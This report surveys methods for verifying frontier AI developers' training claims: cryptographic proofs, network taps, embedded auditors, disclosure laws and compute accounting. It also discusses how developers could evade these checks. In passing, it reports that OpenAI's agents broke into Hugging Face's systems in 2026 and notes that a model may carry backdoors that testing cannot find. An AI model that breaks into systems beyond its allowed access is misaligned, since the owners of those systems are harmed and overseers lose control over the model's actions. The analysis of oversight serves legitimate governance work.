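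Before training begins, the auditor chooses a random seed and commits to it without revealing it. She reveals it only after the run has ended and she has signed the last link of the chain. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers she will check, and because she committed to it, she can't change her choices after seeing the record.

The developer then repeats each chosen step on its own GPUs and passes the intermediate values to a public checking program, which runs inside a system that produces a zero-knowledge proof of its computation. The program first confirms that the values match the published fingerprints, then recomputes a random sample of them exactly as the GPU should have, including rounding. It does this in whole numbers by splitting each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits. If 1% of the entries in a table of results are wrong, a random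 sample of 4,605 entries will miss all the wrong ones about once in 10²⁰ tries.

The developer must be able to supply the weights for any step the auditor might choose. At 405 billion parameters, one copy takes 810 gigabytes, so 100 steps take 81 terabytes. For a run of 100,000 steps, the developer would have to store about a thousand times as much or recreate old steps exactly from saved checkpoints.

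### Why the developer's own fingerprints are not enough

So far, the developer has produced all the evidence. It could do a harmless training run on a few machines elsewhere and publish the fingerprints from that run as the record of its main cluster, while the cluster trained something else. The developer would pass every challenge, because the fingerprints describe a valid computation. A proof shows that the developer knows a suitable training history, but not that the cluster computed it.

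*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) makes the same point about proofs of model replies. Such a proof shows that the prover has a valid computation, but not which GPU performed it. Song considers this harmless for replies, since recomputing a valid answer afterwards takes at least as much work as giving an honest one. It is a problem for training, because a verifier worried about a secret model wants to know what else the chips were doing.

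Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore add a record that the developer doesn't control. An auditor installs network taps, devices that fingerprint the data passing through the cables between servers. If the developer has fixed the order of its arithmetic and the settings of its communication software, the inputs of a step completely determine that traffic, so when the developer repeats the step, it must reproduce the traffic that the taps recorded. The harmless run from the few machines elsewhere would fail this check because its traffic would not match what crossed the main cluster's cables.

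In a version for early adopters, the developer's existing network cards would do the fingerprinting and sign the results. Verifiers would have to trust the cards' manufacturer and firmware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want auditor-owned taps in any agreement that must hold against well-resourced opponents.

Baker and colleagues also include network taps among their six layers of verification, partly because inspectors could attach some versions to existing chips. They consider it an unsolved problem to tell from the intercepted data whether a cluster ran only the declared work. The June 2026 design has a related gap because the software that moves data between NVIDIA chips has no stable public format, so somebody must first define which bytes on the cable correspond to which numbers in the model. There is also no openly designed tap yet that can fingerprint traffic at 400 gigabits per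 second.

The tap also requires some of the trust that the proof was supposed to make unnecessary. The auditor no longer sees the weights, but she needs access to the building, and both sides have to trust that nobody has tampered with the device. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues don't cover a tap that is compromised or helps the developer cheat in their security analysis.

### Estimates, gaps and exclusions

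Nobody has built this system, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that for a run the size of Meta's, the developer would pay about 2 to 10% extra, or $2–10 million on a budget of $100 million. They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips.

The largest item in the budget is based on a measurement. Making the results exactly repeatable slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with sequences of 8,192. The researchers apply the same range to a model 58 times larger. Training runs of that size usually also split individual layers across the chips in a server, and existing methods for making the communication between those chips repeatable reduce its bandwidth by at least 64%. The researchers propose to write a replacement for these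 methods.

The proving times and costs are estimates based on assumed speeds. Proving one full training step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000, so the auditor would request only a few full steps and many smaller checks, for about $326,000 in total. No one has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this their highest-risk milestone and say that failure would force them to redesign the protocol. Even success would cover only a model of one million parameters, and the invented developer's model is 405,000 times as large.

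The design shares the weakness of segment retraining because the auditor checks only a sample of steps. If she checks 1,000 steps out of 100,000 and only one step is false, she has a 1% chance of catching it. Proving every step at $14,000 each would cost the developer $1.4 billion, fourteen times its training budget. That is far below 500,000 times, but no company would volunteer for it. The researchers describe the protocol as good enough for detection, which is a weaker claim than "proof" would normally mean.

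There are four exclusions, and together they cover much of current practice:

- In mixture-of-experts models, a routing component decides during the run which parts of the model process each token. The specification cannot fix these choices in advance, so the developer would have to fingerprint them as they occur.
- In reinforcement learning, the developer would also have to commit to the random seeds behind the model's answers and to the grader. If the grader is itself a trained model, its training needs a commitment of its own.
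- When several data centres share a run, different parties may control the links between them, and no single auditor can watch every cable.
- Traffic between the chips inside one server never reaches the tap.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard all four as extensions that would not change the basic design. The invented developer's model is dense, so its pre-training would be a suitable first case. But the proof would stop before the reinforcement learning stage, which matters most to the developer's reward claim.

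### Proving the result and leaving the history alone

Liang and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the cost of proving training steps. Although the "PoT" in zkLLMPoT stands for "proof of training", their proof does not cover the training computation. They argue that people rely on claims about what training achieved, and that a developer can support those claims by proving how the finished model performs.

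The order of events does much of the work:

1. The auditor decides what to measure and which results she will accept.
2. The developer fixes the program that computes the measurement and commits to its weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and reveals them.
4. The developer runs the model on them and proves the resulting score.

In symbols, the proof establishes

$$v = L\big(F_\theta(S)\big)$$

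where S is the set of test texts, F with index θ is the model with the committed weights, L is the measurement, and v is the score. Since the developer commits before it sees S, it cannot train the model on the test or replace it with one that does better.

L can be the ordinary prediction error, the difference in error between two groups of texts (as a check for fairness), or a score for refusing dangerous requests. The auditor can also measure the error on a single document, and an unusually low value suggests that the model memorized it. This is the closest the method comes to revealing what was in the training data. If a developer had promised to leave out a pathology paper, an unusually low error on it would suggest that the developer broke that promise, but a normal error would not show that the paper was absent.

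The proof covers a single pass through the model, so the computation it needs does not depend on how long training took. Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, with less than half a second for checking. These times are for 512 tokens of text and include only the operations the researchers covered. They timed the operations separately on synthetic numbers, estimated some of the times from curves fitted to other measurements, and added the results. They report a further 138 to 206 seconds for committing to the weights of the smaller models. At 13 billion parameters, a safety test with 1,000 questions of this length would take about 36 hours of proving if the proofs ran one after another. That is slow but feasible, even for a company that finished training years ago.

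The certificate verifies none of the invented developer's claims about its run. A model that the developer had stolen, or had trained on forbidden documents with ten times the declared compute, would receive the same certificate as an honestly trained model with equal scores. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol does not tie the weights to the full training process, and warn against reading it as a broader guarantee of safety or provenance. The protocol can show that one checkpoint scores better than an earlier one, but not that training turned the earlier checkpoint into the later one.

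Committing before the test makes the selection claim less important. If the developer must commit to one candidate before the auditor writes her questions, the chance of a lucky pass falls from 64% in the earlier example to 5%, no matter how many candidates it trained. This assumes that the errors come from luck with particular questions. If the whole type of test has a blind spot, the developer can find a candidate that exploits it by running similar tests in private. The auditor must also count attempts, or a developer that fails can commit to the next candidate and try again.

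The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on whether the auditor can find the danger by testing. If she cares about average performance on ordinary medical questions, she can test the model on fresh ones and has little reason to ask how it learned to answer them. But a proof of high scores does not rule out rare behaviour on inputs she would not think to try, such as a backdoor that testing cannot find. If she fears that, knowing the training data would at least give her somewhere to look. Even with a proven run, she would still want to test the model, because nobody can yet calculate from a flawless training record how a model will behave.

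### Tying replies to the tested weights

A certificate for the finished model is of little use if the company then serves a different one. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype for proving that a particular reply came from a particular set of committed weights. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), evaluators could use it to confirm that the public receives the model they tested, and regulators could use it to require that companies serve only approved models. Such proofs would also help developers expose insiders or intruders who tamper with a model in use, according to the page for the *AViD Workshop 2026*, held by the research organisation FAR.AI.

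Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. The prover handles about 110 tokens per second on a single GPU. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and a 24-thread CPU checks it in 17 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Proving takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with standard software. Infobae, citing Anthropic's paper, reports that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

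The team used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound and reveals nothing about the weights. That proof does not automatically cover the software. *Sable* (2026), which describes a competing system, notes that the programs in C++ and CUDA (NVIDIA's language for GPUs) have only been tested. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

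FlashProve covers a model that differs slightly from the one companies normally serve. It uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the next token by a fixed rule, while commercial services use floating-point numbers and some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* (2026) that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary floating-point replies with the whole-number model's first choices, and none matched at every position. So a mismatch does not show that a provider cheated. FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens and to mixture-of-experts models, and it hides the weights but not the architecture.

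Song sees the whole-number version as a fundamental mistake, because an honest provider running its normal software may be unable to produce a proof. Worse, the failures would depend on the model's hidden calculations and so reveal something about them. His alternative accepts ordinary floating-point serving and checks random parts of the calculation within a tolerance for rounding, but it proves a weaker claim. At his default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Lowering that limit from a half to a tenth would increase the number of samples the provider must prove per reply from 315 to 2,073.

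In principle, the three kinds of proof could share one fingerprint. The developer would prove that the declared run produced the fingerprinted weights, that these weights passed the auditor's test, and that they generated the reply a customer saw. For now the fingerprints differ, because the June 2026 design commits to the floating-point weights that training produces, while zkLLMPoT and FlashProve work with whole-number versions. To join the proofs, a developer would also have to prove each conversion, and the verifier would have to decide whether a test of the converted model counts as a test of the original.

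### What the developer puts into a proof, and what it keeps out

A fingerprint fixes a set of numbers but does not show that the developer has described them correctly. In the June 2026 design, for example, the developer commits to the starting weights before the run, but the proof does not yet cover where they came from. The invented developer could first train on pathogen documents, commit to the resulting weights as its "starting" weights, and then prove that the run itself included no such documents. Shavit suggests generating the starting weights from a short seed, which would prevent this, provided the developer also proved that it had used the seed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list such a proof as a future upgrade, because nobody has yet specified the initialization exactly enough.

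Descriptions of the data raise a similar difficulty. The developer could commit in advance to a limit on the share of documents that a public classifier flags as dangerous, then prove that a random sample stays within it. But if the classifier missed a paper on growing a pathogen, the proof would still be valid even though the claim that the data contain no such papers was false. Similarly, a zkLLMPoT proof of a refusal score is only as informative as the requests the auditor thought to test. With FlashProve, a customer can confirm that the committed weights produced her reply, but she needs other evidence that these are the weights the safety evaluators examined.

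Computations that the developer never submits are harder still. A provider that chooses which requests to prove can answer the others with any model, and at 70 times the normal cost, it would have good reason to prove only a few. A developer with a certified model can also train an uncertified one. Taps make this more difficult on the cables they cover, but a job small enough for one server sends nothing over those cables, and a cluster in another country may have no taps. To find hidden data centres, Baker and colleagues turn to satellite images, suppliers' records, intelligence agencies and people who work there.

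## The case for auditors inside the company

A proof or rerunning a segment of training can confirm a computation that the developer has listed, but an auditor inside the company can also ask employees about jobs left off the list. Someone there usually knows about those jobs, because engineers schedule them, researchers discuss the results, and the finance department pays for the chips.

The other argument for inside access is that many safety-relevant claims are about decisions and practices. A developer may say that it never releases a model that fails a safety test, or that a committee must approve every change to a grader. Repeating the training would not show whether staff followed such a rule when a release was running late. Brundage and colleagues, in their 2026 proposal for frontier AI audits, also warn against testing one part of a company properly and applying the result to the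 whole company. For example, a certificate for the released model does not cover a more capable model that only the company's staff use.

### What an auditor can use

Developers keep their code in a repository, which stores every change with its author and date. To check the hypothetical developer's data claim, an auditor could read the filter that removed pathogen documents and see whether anyone loosened it halfway through. But she would also need to know which version of the code ran, and the repository shows only which versions existed.

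An auditor inside the company can read the log of the job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs. The log lists what ran, when, and on how many chips, including jobs that the developer left out of its public account. It is therefore especially useful for checking the compute and selection claims, which may be false if the developer left anything out. If the log lists 900 large jobs and the developer's account covers 700 of them, the auditor can ask about the other 200. She can also compare the log with electricity and cloud bills, much as a financial auditor compares invoices with payments. A forger would have to alter all these records consistently. However, the log covers only the machines that the scheduler manages.

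The most direct evidence for the reward claim is the reward configuration, the settings that determine which grader the training software calls and which text it sends to that grader. If the software sent the whole output instead of only the final answer, the grader received the chain of thought, a mistake some developers have made.

Internal messages and interviews are more relevant to reasons and definitions. Suppose researchers argued in a chat about whether to release "candidate 3" or "candidate 5". Those messages would be strong evidence against the selection claim even if the developer had since deleted the other weights, and they would show what the team meant by "candidate". The auditor can also interview people separately to find out where their accounts differ. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it used existing internal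 documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees.

A whistleblower can help even when the auditor does not know what to ask. This is most valuable for claims of absence, because hiding a large project takes many people. If 30 people know about a secret training run, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%$$

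If only three people know, the chance that at least one reports falls to 14%. Even that assumes each person decides independently, which is generous because everyone in a company watches what happens to the first person who speaks. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If such fear cut each person's chance of reporting from 5% to 1%, the chance that at least one of the 30 would report would fall to 26%.

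Legal protection is meant to prevent this, but it has limits. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not include private evaluators among those recipients.

METR's later work at Anthropic gives some idea of what inside access can reveal about training. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that in November 2026 METR published a review of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, based on about 11 weeks of work with internal data and on interviews with employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the reviewers identified three unreleased models whose training runs had ended between July and October, and another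 from 2022. They were also confident that a faster increase in training compute had not caused the acceleration. They could hardly have learned this from tests of public models alone. But the codenames Anthropic gave METR differed from its internal ones, so matching these models to entries in a scheduler log would have required Anthropic's help.

### How much trust each level of audit requires

Brundage and colleagues call their four levels of assurance AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word. The costs are Brundage and colleagues' own rough estimates.

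| Level | Time and cost | Main evidence | What the auditor can catch | What she still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Tests of several model versions; written statements about training | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Most of what the company tells her |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs and data; computing and decision records; interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving her |
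| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; continuous monitoring; any relevant employee | Most concealment; large undisclosed runs, if the computing records are adequate | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware tests; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks or a flaw in well-studied cryptography |

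At AAL-1, the hypothetical developer could give the auditor a signed statement that no reward signal ever depended on the chain of thought, and she could do little more than pass it on. At AAL-2, she could examine a sample of reward configurations. If any of them sent the chain of thought to the grader, that would refute the claim, but if none did, the configurations outside the sample would still be unchecked. She has the authority to examine any system she likes only at AAL-3.

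The records an auditor would use at AAL-3 include accounts of computing use with cryptographic "proof of training". At AAL-4 the auditors add attestation by the chips, take some of the hardware apart to look for tampering, and offer bounties to whistleblowers who report unaccounted-for computing. Several teams with no shared dependencies each verify the results. The strongest form of inside audit therefore relies on the technical methods it might seem to replace, and has the same gaps.

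Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They acknowledged that audits at these levels can find mistakes but are less likely to find fraud. Such audits are still useful, since many false claims about training probably start as mistakes, but they fall well short of the standard for verification in principle, which must hold even if files are forged and employees lie. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

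### What developers must disclose, and what they have opened

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must follow a European Commission template, which covers the types of source and the most heavily scraped web domains but not individual documents. Developers must also keep technical documentation on the training process, including key design choices, data and computing power, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, also requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training datasets.

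In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that they had found no such EU summary from any leading developer, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Some companies had at most added a paragraph or two about training data to other documents. The researchers found five summaries to assess, mostly from open-source developers. All but Microsoft's, for its Phi model, met their standard, including those from small teams.

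The Commission had no power to enforce the duty at the time, and Blankvoort and colleagues suspected the companies of taking advantage of this. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even full compliance would do little to confirm the invented developer's data claim, because the developer could truthfully name every source and still have missed that one of them contained a paper on growing a pathogen.

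In the United States, the largest steps have been voluntary. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. On 29 September both companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the signatories pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* notes that the one-page accord did not specify how such reviews should work.

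Anthropic has gone further in carrying out its pledge. In October it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. It also encouraged employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can publish without the company's approval, subject to redactions in a few categories. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

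OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is to have six people at the company for four months, and their work includes assessing a claim about training itself, "Training did not incentivize subversion". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which Apollo will receive selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, and records of interventions during training, and can talk to researchers who know the context. An auditor would need this kind of evidence to check the invented developer's reward claim, but whoever decides which models and checkpoints are "selected" and which data are "relevant" has considerable discretion.

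METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities within that run and sample checkpoints and transcripts, but the first phase does not cover other runs. However thorough METR is, it could not confirm from this run alone that something never happened anywhere in OpenAI's training.

The smallest of these projects with published terms is a six-week pilot by the nonprofit research lab Transluce that was due to start in early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models, selected internal tests, and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. Apollo's team is due to stay four months, so most of the findings from OpenAI's programme will probably not appear until 2027.

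### Who controls the evidence

A verifier who retrains random segments chooses them herself, but OpenAI's terms let the company make many of the choices about access. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI can refuse, and it must approve the people Transluce sends. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts the Apollo team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

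Apollo can publish information from staff conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects the company from rumours, but it makes interviews useful mainly as leads to other evidence.

Publishing refusals gives the company a reason to grant requests. Transluce will disclose what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report without redactions. But an auditor can report a refusal only if she knew what to request. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research planned a two-day investigation at OpenAI.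 Reuters reports that they eventually spent six days there over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last, after noticing gaps. If a developer has removed a training run from every list, auditors may have no gap to notice.

Somebody has to read the logs, even when they are complete. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the team investigating the Hugging Face incident had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. The transcripts of a large reinforcement learning run could pose the same problem. And if nobody recorded an experiment properly at the time, an auditor given access a year later cannot recover the missing record. Continuous monitoring from the start of a run would help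 with both problems. Brundage and colleagues rely on it more heavily at the higher levels for another reason: AI systems change constantly, so an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

Auditors may also depend on the companies they examine. Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and Transluce takes none for its pilot, but neither could do this work unless the companies gave it access. METR and Redwood stood by their report on the Hugging Face incident and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

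Brundage and colleagues would require auditors at AAL-3 to be paid by someone other than the company they audit. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a separate body that audits the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. These rules would make auditors less dependent on developers, but a developer that can end a voluntary arrangement would still have some influence over its auditors. A legal right of access would address that influence more directly.

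Trade secrets are harder to get around, because they overlap with the facts in dispute. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Giving a few evaluators deep access is meant to solve this, but their readers then see less of the evidence. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced the conclusions about risk in METR's November report, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that heavy redaction made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the details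 would have shown competitors how to speed up as well.

Anyone outside the company must therefore trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is probably better for the public, since METR has less to gain from a flattering result. A rival government might not accept this arrangement and would want its own inspectors. Brundage and colleagues allow for this at AAL-4, where auditors may have to come from several countries.

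### What penalties for false statements add

A penalty can make up for a low chance of discovery, at least against a developer that weighs costs and benefits. If the developer would gain g from a lie, faces a penalty F, and has a probability p that somebody will prove the lie, then lying pays only if

$$g > pF$$

Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could gain €30 million by giving the Commission false information about its training data. The maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be €600 million, so a chance of discovery above 5% would make the lie unprofitable. An audit far too weak to verify the claim could therefore still discourage the developer from lying. Smaller fines deter much less. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If the fine were the only consequence, a developer that gained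 $30 million from one such statement would profit even if the state always caught it.

A penalty for lying does not give the verifier any new evidence about the training run. She infers that the developer is telling the truth from her beliefs about what it would gain by lying, how much it fears the fine and how likely a lie is to be discovered. If a lie would leave no trace, the chance of discovery is close to zero and even an enormous fine has little effect.

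The threat of a fine also does more to discourage lies than honest mistakes. An executive might sincerely sign the invented developer's reward claim without knowing that one misconfigured grader had received the chain of thought for a week. SB 53 exempts statements that a developer makes in good faith and that are reasonable under the circumstances. A cautious developer can also reduce its legal risk by claiming less. It might replace "we removed all documents on dangerous pathogens", which could prove false, with "we take steps to reduce harmful content", which is almost impossible to disprove and gives an auditor very little to check.

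## Claims about how much compute was used

A figure for training compute is much harder to weaken than a promise to reduce harmful content. It is also the easiest of the invented developer's four claims to check, because training leaves two separate kinds of evidence. The model's size and the amount of training data determine how many operations the training needed, and the chips that did the work filled a building and drew power for weeks. A developer that declares a false number has to make both kinds of evidence match it.

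### Estimating the figure twice

The verifier can estimate compute from the model using the approximation that matched Meta's figure earlier, C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For the invented developer, this gives the same 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The factor of 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to pass each token through the model (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to compute the gradient.

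The formula ignores most of the computation in attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another. That computation grows with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵ for Meta's model. The formula's result is about 6% lower. In a mixture-of-experts model, N includes only the parameters that are active for each token.

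The estimate from the hardware multiplies four numbers:

$$C = n \times H \times L \times U$$

Here n is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of each chip, L is the length of the run, and U is the utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Meta used 16,384 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Suppose the invented developer used the same number, each with a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second, at 40% utilization. The run would then have taken

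$$L = \frac{3.8 \times 10^{25}}{16{,}384 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.40} \approx 5.9 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 68\ \text{days}$$

Chips fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data and for the results of earlier calculations. According to Erben and colleagues, utilization in language model training is typically between 20% and 60%, so the run would take between 45 and 136 days. If the developer claimed to have finished in 30 days on this cluster, that would imply a utilization of about 90%, which the verifier would have good reason to doubt.

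The two estimates differed on average by a factor of 1.4 for 23 models whose developers had published enough detail. Erben and colleagues want the EU to require both estimates and would treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance.

The comparison catches careless lies better than careful ones, because the developer supplies the inputs to both formulas. If it understates the number of tokens and the number of days by the same fraction, both estimates will be too low but still match. The verifier therefore needs some figures from elsewhere, possibly from electricity records. A cloud company knows how many chips a developer rented and for how long, but the developer could split a run among several companies or use its own data centre. Erben and colleagues also suggest estimating compute from test scores, since models trained with more compute tend to do better. But a surprisingly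 good score could also come from better data or a better algorithm.

### Why "at most" is harder than "at least"

Adding up the compute used in each step of a transcript gives a lower bound on the total, which is enough to support a claim of "at least 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP". This helps detect exaggeration by a developer, such as a contractor that charges for training it never did.

Regulators mostly worry about developers that understate their compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and places extra duties on its developer. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ because they thought the lower figure would capture too many models. The invented developer would exceed that higher threshold only if it had hidden another 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have taken 111 more days on the same cluster.

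A complete transcript can rule out some undeclared compute. If it begins with random weights from a committed seed and every step checks out, the developer cannot have made extra updates between the first checkpoint and the last. But undeclared compute can also go into producing the training data. The developer could secretly train a much larger model, have it write a few trillion tokens of textbooks and exercises, and declare only the run that learned from them. Those tokens would look like any other text in the transcript.

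This would undermine the developer's safety case, in which the developer argues that the model is unlikely to be much more capable than others of similar scale. The claim "no more than 3.8 × 10²⁵" supports that argument only if the verifier has accounted for every chip that could have contributed to training.

### Accounting for the chips in known data centres

Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting. Owners of large clusters would declare them, and users would declare what they ran. The verifier would check that the declared work took place, add up its operations, and compare the total with what the chips could have done in the same period. Baker and colleagues count chips because electricity has too many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up too little space to find.

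Let the highest utilization that anyone could achieve be U with index max, and let C with index v be the compute the verifier has confirmed. The hidden work on a cluster can then be no more than

$$C_{hidden} \le n \times H \times L \times U_{max} - C_v$$

At a maximum utilization of 60%, the invented developer's chips could have performed 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 68 days, which is 1.9 × 10²⁵ more than the 3.8 × 10²⁵ it declared. The developer could have claimed 40% utilization while actually reaching 60%, and used the difference for something else. So a verifier who has counted every chip in the building may still have missed a run half as large as the declared one and almost twice the EU's current threshold.

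To reduce this gap, Baker and colleagues would attach sensors that measure power, temperature and electromagnetic signals. Inspectors might detect undeclared work if the declared jobs seem unnecessarily slow, the chips use more power than those jobs need, or the detailed pattern of power use doesn't match them. A few ordinary electricity meters could measure the power use of a whole data centre. Measuring each chip would give a smaller margin of error but might require changes to the servers. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

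The verifier then has to decide how efficient she expects the developer to be. If she assumes very efficient software, an honest developer with slow software won't be able to account for all its chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that she could help such a developer speed up, perhaps with compensation.

A dishonest developer can also exploit differences between machines. In an example from the same paper, one server can do 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, while a second can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The developer claims to have put each job on the server less suited to it, for a total of 200 operations, but actually swaps the jobs and does 400. The verifier can prevent this by accepting only efficient allocations of work.

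Small percentage errors matter more as the developer's fleet grows. If the hypothetical developer ran 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization for a year, it would use about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and its declared run would be 3% of that. If the verifier could account for the year's work to within 5%, the unaccounted 5% could still include an undeclared run 1.6 times as large as the declared one.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper by Cankaya, therefore describes a design that checks individual jobs instead of relying on totals. Network taps fingerprint the traffic of every job, and the verifier later has a random sample of the jobs checked. Accounting for the chips is an additional defence against jobs that the taps miss.

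### Looking for chips that nobody declared

Accounting for known data centres is of little use if the developer also has a secret one. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will exploit whichever part of the verification system is least likely to catch it, so the whole is about as strong as its weakest part. A cheat might also split the work between a declared data centre and a secret one, and stay below the limit of detection in both.

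Governments could start with a list of large clusters. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The invented developer would not have had to report its cluster, which reaches only a sixth of this speed but could do the declared run five times in a year. Around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would also need help from other governments to check them.

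*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that one state can learn the broad shape of another's computing and power infrastructure without its cooperation, but cannot reliably learn what the chips compute. Satellite images could therefore reveal a data centre without showing whether it is training AI or forecasting the weather.

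Baker and colleagues also propose tracking chips from the factory until their owners destroy them. The verifier would pick random chips from a register and check that each is where its owner says it is. NVIDIA was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, and 16,384 chips would be about 1% of that. If 1% of the chips on a register are missing, 300 random checks are about 95% likely to find at least one missing chip, as with false segments. The chips need identifying marks that are hard to copy, or the owner could show the verifier a different chip. Chips bought before the register existed are a bigger problem, because the verifier has to reconstruct where they went.

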